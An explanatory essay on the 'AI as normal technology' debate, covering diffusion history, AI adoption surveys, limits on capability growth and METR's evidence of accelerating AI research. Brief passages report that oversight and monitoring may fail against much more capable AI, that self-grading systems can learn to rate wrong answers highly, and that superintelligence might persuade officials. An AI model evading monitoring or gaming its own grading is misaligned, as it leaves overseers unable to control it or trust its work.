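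A more serious version of the objection concerns AI companies, governments and armed forces, which the AI Futures Project expects to be the most important adopters. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop them from automating their research. Once they had superintelligence, it could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

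Narayanan and Kapoor again answer that the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. That is a good answer for economic growth, since a trial with thousands of patients takes time however clever its designer is. It is less convincing for power, because a government or company with far better AI than its rivals might not need the rest of the economy to adopt AI to gain power over them. The essay excludes military AI, which leaves this possibility largely unexamined.

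The AI Futures Project also doubts that the speed limits are fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, which could improve. The comparison is uneven, since teenagers already have years of experience of moving around in the world, but it does show that no law of nature requires twenty years. Gradual change can also be fast. The group compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

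It takes a similar view of the supposed ceilings on performance. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and found better ways to combine their judgments, so it sees no reason to set the limit at people's current performance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed limit. Better data and training can improve forecasts, but they expect a skilled team with fairly simple tools to capture nearly all of the gain.

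In his keynote, Narayanan described a race between people assisted by AI and AI acting alone. The race will be a fair test only if the people's tools stay simple. If they can use the best AI available, they should never lose by much, because they can always copy its answer. A tie would then show little about what the people contributed.

### A machine that learns the next job

Past automation left people with other things to do. When AI takes over writing code, engineers can spend more time deciding what to build, and Narayanan expects human effort to keep shifting towards judgment and evaluation. The objection is that an AI general enough to learn new tasks better than people do would soon be better at whatever job they move to.

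In the Asterisk article, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI would by definition be better than people at shifting to new tasks. But they deny that such a system is coming soon, and they doubt that ability alone decides who does a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Narayanan's slides show that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and this forecast apparently doesn't rest on any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

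Narayanan also has a reply that doesn't depend on what AI can do. He argues that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity, even if the AI were perfectly aligned, so people should refuse to allow it. He is recommending this more than predicting it. A company that kept people in charge might lose customers to one that didn't, and he grants that preventing this will take policy and difficult political work.

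Whether people *could* keep control is a separate dispute. The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people. It expects them to fail against much more capable systems, just as a good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a determined intelligence agency. These arguments allow for a plateau of several decades but give strong reason to doubt a permanent one, which would require AI never to become that capable or people never to give it that much freedom.

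### The word "normal"

Some critics accept much of the analysis but object to the name. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that benchmarks can mislead and that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. But she thinks these points understate AI's impact, because what matters is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that the phrase brings to mind smartphones and autocorrect, while Narayanan seems to be imagining a gradual path to AI that could run a company on its own.

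The word "normal" has also drawn criticism from education. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a university series on critical perspectives on AI, Watters (2026) treats calling AI normal as, at the very least, a rhetorical move. "Normal" can mean that something usually happens, but it can also suggest that nobody should make a fuss about it. The journalist Thompson sums up the view partly by listing things that are normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, powerful monopolies and lost jobs, and someone who has just lost a job might hear that list as an excuse.

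Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring the harms that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies, such as inequality. Narayanan tells policymakers in his slides to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence. In their guide, the two admit that "normal" may have misled people. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they feared it wouldn't convey what they were arguing against.

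## How fast do major technologies spread, and how fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will take decades to change the economy relies partly on a comparison with electricity. The economist Paul David made the same comparison in 1990 to explain the Solow paradox, named after Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. His figures, repeated in Faster, Please's *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, show that at the turn of the century, after Edison's light bulb of 1879, only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

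### Why factories took so long

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how individual electric motors replaced this system between 1880 and 1930. Many factories began with "group drive", in which an electric motor turned a shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory mostly unchanged. The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts, a factory could be a light single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop for changes without shutting down the others.

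Most owners waited because their old plants still worked, and scrapping them didn't pay. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, when large regional power companies took over from generators inside individual factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that electricity's share of American manufacturing power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

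Electricity may not have been the only cause. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour better. The economist Richard Langlois, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), credits America's tolerance for creative destruction more than any particular technology.

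Total factor productivity across the whole private economy rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, so even this surge was not a decisive transition.

### Adoption lags

Electricity was not unusually slow to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. It inferred these lags from the shape of each technology's growth in each country, using an economic model.

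Lags vary widely around the average. Comin and Hobijn's working version (2008) put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, and differences between countries only 18%. Newer technologies also had shorter lags, a trend that began long before computers. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years.

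Generative AI's adoption lag was decades shorter than that average. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), it reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. International figures are rough, and the same report's figure for the United States, 28.3%, is about half of what several American surveys find. But an adoption lag measures only the time until a country starts to use a technology, and even steam-era factories with a single electric motor had started to use electricity.

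### The S-shaped curve

When researchers plot the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology, they often get an S. Adoption starts slowly because few people know what the technology is good for, speeds up as others learn from them, and slows again when few non-users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share of adopters at time t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the year in which adoption reaches half and r is the speed. The odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) grow by a factor of e^r every year. Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, which takes ln 81 ÷ r years, or about 4.4 ÷ r.

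We can estimate r for AI from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, as tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The odds therefore rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in a little under 11 months, so r is about 0.5.

| | r | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
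| Electricity's share of US factory power, at the pace of 1919–29 | 0.14 | about 31 years |
| Share of US firms using AI, at the pace of 2025–26 | 0.5 | about 9 years |

At the faster rate, 90% of American firms would use AI by about 2033, but this extrapolates from less than a year of data, and some small firms may never need AI. The two rows also measure different things, since a factory that got 80% of its power from electricity depended on it, while a firm counts as an AI user if someone there used a chatbot last week. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the logistic curve no longer fits once researchers measure how intensively people use a technology.

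A technology therefore has several adoption curves. In a hypothetical example, half of all firms have tried AI by year 5 (r = 0.5), half use it regularly by year 10 (r = 0.3), and half have reorganised their work around it by year 25 (r = 0.15, close to the factory rate).

| Year | Have tried it | Use it regularly | Have reorganised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 18% | 5% |
| 10 | 92% | 50% | 10% |
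| 20 | over 99% | 95% | 32% |
| 30 | over 99% | over 99% | 68% |

In year 10 of this example, the technology would seem to have almost finished spreading if we looked only at first use, but to have hardly begun if we looked at reorganised work.

### How people use AI

American surveys from 2026 show a similar gap. In a survey by a technology industry association, three quarters of adults had used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and 30% used it every day (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Frequent use is rising fastest. In polls by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August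 (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). The August figure is well below the 30% that Wham reports, so it is less certain how many adults use AI frequently than that the number is rising.

In August 2026, 40.5% of American workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it for only 5.3% of all working hours, according to nationally representative surveys in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist 2026) puts the share of workers at 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. The fall over the summer may be noise, but the surveys show no clear rise over those nine months. The share of working hours has grown over a longer period. An earlier estimate, which Narayanan cites in his World Bank slides, was between 0.5% and 3.5%.

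Heavy use is also concentrated. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers didn't use AI even once a month. The 9% who saved at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their ten most important tasks they used AI for. People in many occupations used it, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did the task used AI for it. If people doing nearly identical work differ this much, AI's abilities can't be the only limit on its use.

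Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, are at an earlier stage. Stanford HAI found that organisations' use of agents was still below 10% in nearly every business function. Personal agents, which can send email or buy things through a user's own accounts, have spread quickly by one measure. Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). But this only measures first use, and many of those people may not have given Muse anything important to do.

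leevinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk by a scholar of technology studies, calls all this normal to the point of being boring. Early adopters show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful. Stanford HAI calls the speed historic. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the talk is about how people come to rely on a tool and the speed record is for trying one.

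### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in whom each source counts and what it counts as adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed senior executives in four countries, reports one of the higher figures. Another comes from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers buy.

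| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | US employers of all sizes | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
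| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |

*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes Ramp's figure as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers aren't a random sample and its data leave out free tools, so the figure could be too high or too low. McKinsey's respondents often work for very large companies, which use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Census figure for American firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October.

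The Census survey is the best guide to the whole economy, although it has problems too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses responded during a special round of questions on AI, which still left about 117,000 answers. The wording has also changed twice. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question, which raised the measured rate from about 10% to 18% almost immediately. In October 2026, after an executive order, it began to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, with little visible effect.

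Most firms that use AI don't use it deeply. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones.

### Effects on productivity and jobs

Reorganising work is an investment that official statistics mostly leave out. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. It sells about 10% less that year, so its measured productivity falls, even though the ten have built something valuable. When the new methods later raise output, the statistics overstate the productivity gain because they never recorded the investment behind it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after the shape of its graph, which dips and then rises.

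In a 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American productivity for investments of this kind in computer hardware and software. The adjusted level was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap therefore widened by about 0.35 percentage points a year, which matters for economic statistics but is tiny compared with explosive growth. They found that AI's own effect was small but growing.

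The J-curve can explain why a powerful technology has not yet raised productivity. But a technology that will never do much for productivity looks the same in its early years, so weak productivity figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

Measured productivity gains from AI are smaller across the whole workforce than in studies of some specific jobs. Stanford HAI reports gains of 14% to 26% in studies of customer support and software development, but weaker or negative effects on tasks that need more judgment. Across all workers, the tracker estimates that AI saves 2.1% of working hours, or about 24 minutes per hour of use. If workers turned all the saved time into extra output, labour productivity would rise once, by about 2%. The time savings are workers' own estimates, and some workers may finish early instead of producing more.

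Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That fits the other results, because even a 20% gain on tasks that take up 5% of working time raises productivity by only about 1%, which an executive could easily miss. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

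The Census Bureau has asked businesses twice whether AI changed their total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, almost the same as two years earlier. Employment in particular groups can still change a lot when the total barely does. Stanford HAI reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024, while the number of older developers kept growing. AI is a plausible cause, but a fall in hiring for other reasons would also affect the youngest workers first. Neither result covers pay, so AI could be holding down wages without changing the number of jobs.

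Firms that use AI more extensively may see larger effects. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in their operations tended to perform better and were more likely to report cutting jobs. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers accounted for this deeper use. These are correlations, and successful firms can afford more AI. But if the link is causal, today's small effects on employment are a poor guide to the effects after firms reorganise.

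### Is AI like electricity?

AI has a large advantage over electricity because it reaches people through phones, computers and internet connections they already have. Factory owners had to wait for power stations and cheaper electricity, then pay for new buildings. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, by the tracker's estimate. This was partly because workers already had computers on their desks.

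Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI can help install itself. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. If this were already speeding up adoption a great deal, firms would probably be adopting AI sooner than they had planned. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, described by TechInformed, compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023 they adopted AI more slowly than they expected. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. More recently firms may have moved ahead of their expectations, but only slightly. In surveys up to May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by early November 25% were using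 it.

The remaining obstacles have less to do with technology. Bick and colleagues found little use of AI in some work that involves care or safety, and they suspect that liability holds people back there. Clerical workers used AI less than expected from its abilities, perhaps because of compliance and data privacy rules. Workers with a lot of autonomy used it more than expected. The survey didn't test these explanations directly, but they are plausible. Even a very capable AI system can't accept legal responsibility for a contract it drafts or authorize its own access to patients' records.

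Old ways of working may slow the spread of AI, as old factories slowed the spread of electricity. Giving employees a chatbot while leaving their jobs unchanged resembles group drive, where an electric motor turned the old shafts. New firms don't have this problem, and Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use among younger firms. If most of the gains come from companies that build their work around AI from the start, the pace will depend on how quickly those companies grow and take customers from older ones. That would probably take longer than nine years, but it could take less time than electrification did.

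All these figures describe the typical firm or worker, so they are good evidence about how fast the wider economy is changing. They are much weaker evidence against the AI Futures Project's objection that a few aggressive adopters will matter most. The Census adoption rate counts a bakery and a leading AI company equally, so it would barely change if every AI company automated its research next year.

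## What could make AI capabilities stop improving?

AI capabilities would stall only if developers ran short of something they need, or if each improvement cost so much more than the last that they gave up. Slow adoption doesn't stop the best AI systems from improving.

Improving AI capabilities requires training compute (the computation used to create a model), data for the model to learn from, and better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute and data. Researchers find those algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, and all of this costs money. A shortage of one input often slows progress without stopping it, because developers can get more out of the others.

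### Chips and electricity

*When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic Institute's essay on how much of Anthropic's research AI now does, includes a scenario in which progress stalls. In one version, chip factories and power grids can't expand fast enough, or a sudden shock cuts the supply of chips or electricity.

Suppose training compute has been growing fourfold a year and a shortage cuts this to 1.3-fold. A hundredfold increase takes ln 100 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor) years, which is 3.3 years at the old pace and 17.6 at the new one. The shortage would delay the next hundredfold increase by about 14 years.

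Better algorithms can make up for much of this. Tadepalli (2026) pools several estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives "effective compute", a rough measure of what developers have to work with.

| Growth of compute per year | Time to 100 times the compute | Time to 100 times the effective compute |
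|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.3-fold | 17.6 years | 3.9 years |

Measured this way, the delay is only about two years. That is optimistic, because a chip shortage would also leave fewer chips for experiments, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly. The efficiency estimate also mixes figures for training models with figures for running them.

A similar calculation works for the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on METR's tests. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to algorithms and the rest to compute. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, each doubling would take about 285 days (131 ÷ 0.46). AI would still be improving quickly, so a chip shortage would cause a stall only if it also slowed algorithmic progress.

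### Investors' patience

AI companies pay for compute with revenue and money from investors. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) thought that the labs had to raise another $20 billion every year.

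If investors lost patience and AI shares fell sharply, companies would keep the money they had already raised, but new money would become more expensive. That would mainly threaten future projects, such as the next data centre or a much larger training run. Installed chips would keep running, and researchers could keep looking for better algorithms. A lab could also move chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue when it most needed money.

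A squeeze that lasted for years would be more serious, because it could slow the growth of compute to roughly the 1.3-fold rate in the example. To stop capabilities from improving, it would also have to affect all the leading developers, since one with enough revenue or government funding could keep going while its rivals cut back.

### Work that nobody can easily grade

Data could also run short, because people have written a limited amount of text. AI can generate its own training data when a computer can check the answers, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such methods, finds that they work for code and mathematics but get worse where nobody can check the answers. A system that grades its own work may learn to produce wrong answers that it grades highly.

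More compute and data might not give AI the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress could then stall with AI that is superhuman at carrying out research but never gets good at deciding what is worth researching, a possibility Anthropic also raises. Further progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer.

AI's research judgment is still weak by some measures. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared the agents' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions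 but were far behind on concrete approaches.

Both tests treat human choices as the right answer, so an AI with better ideas than people would score poorly. Still, they show why judgment is hard to train. If people can't recognise a good idea until years later, developers can't quickly reward a model for having one.

Scarce feedback is less of a problem in AI research than in most fields. Researchers can often find out within days, using a small model, whether a new training method produces a better model for the same compute. Scarce feedback may therefore hold back AI's progress in areas like economic policy much more than it holds back AI research itself.

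Some gains can also happen only once. Developers have recently improved models a lot with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. They could increase the compute used for this much faster than their total compute while it was a small share of the total, but they can't keep doing so once the share is large. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, considered a scenario in which the length of tasks AI can complete would go back to doubling every seven months by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. If that acceleration was a single jump, it is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve next.

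### When AI systems do the research

Diminishing returns could slow AI progress, but AI could supply the extra research effort that harder ideas require. In the idea production function, technology A grows at the rate d × L^λ × A^(−β), where d is a constant, L is research effort, λ is the payoff to extra effort, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on λ and β.

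Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Economists often combine λ and β into a return, λ ÷ β, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If the return is above 1, progress accelerates because each improvement adds more research effort than the harder ideas use up. If it is below 1, progress fades.

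Small differences around 1 have large effects. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| β | Return | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even in the last row this takes only 20 years, so progress can be far from stalling even when the loop is fading. In the first row, the formula predicts infinite efficiency in under eight years. That is impossible, so something the formula leaves out would have to limit growth before then.

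Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli compares several, based on computer chess, computer vision and language models.

| Basis of the estimate | Central return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.20 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli's own, mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

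If λ is 1, Jones's β of about 3 for the American economy gives a return of about a third, while his β of 0.2 for computer chips gives a return of 5. AI software seems to lie between them, close to the threshold.

Tadepalli also thinks the simple formula is wrong to treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one, which would mean that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. His model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In the model, both need to improve, because with efficiency gains alone the tasks left to people would limit progress, and with capability gains alone a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

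His central estimates are a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, though the first only barely. To allow for uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that differ by a factor of about ten. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

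### Why experiments damp the loop

All these calculations treat research as only thinking. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and AI labour can't replace the chips that the tests run on. Tadepalli deliberately leaves this limit out, so his 49% doesn't account for whether the need for experiments would slow progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. In this model, if compute is fixed, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so a hundred times the labour produces ten times the output.

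In the formula for AI research, this is the same as halving λ, which halves every return in the table of estimates. Even the highest central estimate, 1.89, drops to 0.95, and the loop fades. The need for experiment compute is therefore one of the best reasons to doubt that software alone could cause an explosion.

However, halving is probably too pessimistic. Equal importance is only an assumption, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers who choose their experiments better also need fewer. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and researchers can discover this only by running tests that use a lot of compute.

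Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, and 11 named compute as a limit. Some saw it as an engineering problem that more spending could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading AI companies and more often thought progress would require a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change the field, so it is hard to see how a model could learn to find them.

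Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Academics and company researchers both had reasons to lean the way they did. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, while people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, which need to impress investors. The sample was also small, with 182 researchers invited, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR has since measured.

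People can be a bottleneck too. Faster coding alone does little for Narayanan's software engineers because the rest of their work still takes as long as before, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because AI now writes code faster than its engineers can review it. A company can move that bottleneck by automating review as well, but a shortage of chips is much harder to get around.

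### Evidence that progress is speeding up

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that no stall is under way. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

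The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Even 1.1 would be an acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research.

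METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most important finding on whether AI could stall, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

The assessment is also consistent with strong damping. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled:

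1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Experiment compute hasn't sped up either, so labour has to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress, and AI has to keep helping more to maintain that pace. If that help stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate, which was already fast.

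Other estimates of how much AI helps researchers are lower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is relevant to the argument about experiments because it measures how well AI chooses them. Models received eight open-ended AI research problems and a budget of 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The same agent wrote the code for 24 human experts, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the benchmark.

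Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the advantage over experts carries over to real research, a lab could get more than twice as much out of the same chips, which would weaken the case that progress will slow.

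But while the models are getting to a good answer much sooner, the quality of their final results has kept improving at the same pace, doubling about every 14.6 months when measured against the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which suit AI better than much of real research does.

Anthropic's own evidence has a similar pattern. In a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI agents also made far more progress than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

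The results for judgment are more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. Another AI, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But when the researcher's next step was good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

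Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but METR's findings and TasteVal also support it. A harder problem is that all this evidence is limited to what people can measure. If AI stalls because nobody can grade the most important work, benchmark scores could keep rising for some time after the stall begins.

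## Could AI stay superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others?

AI can keep improving and still have large gaps in its abilities. If those gaps lasted, people would remain necessary wherever the economy needed skills that AI lacked.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) made the idea well known. It reported an experiment in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked either with GPT-4, a leading model at the time, or without AI. On a set of tasks that involved developing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The researchers designed another task, advising a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. On that task, consultants with AI reached the correct answer 19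 percentage points less often than those without it. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but people still can't easily tell in advance which tasks AI will get wrong.

### Why capability is uneven

Developers improve AI fastest at work that a computer can grade. Mathematics suits this unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds, which solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which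 OpenAI denies having seen. In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A computer-checkable version in the Lean language followed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

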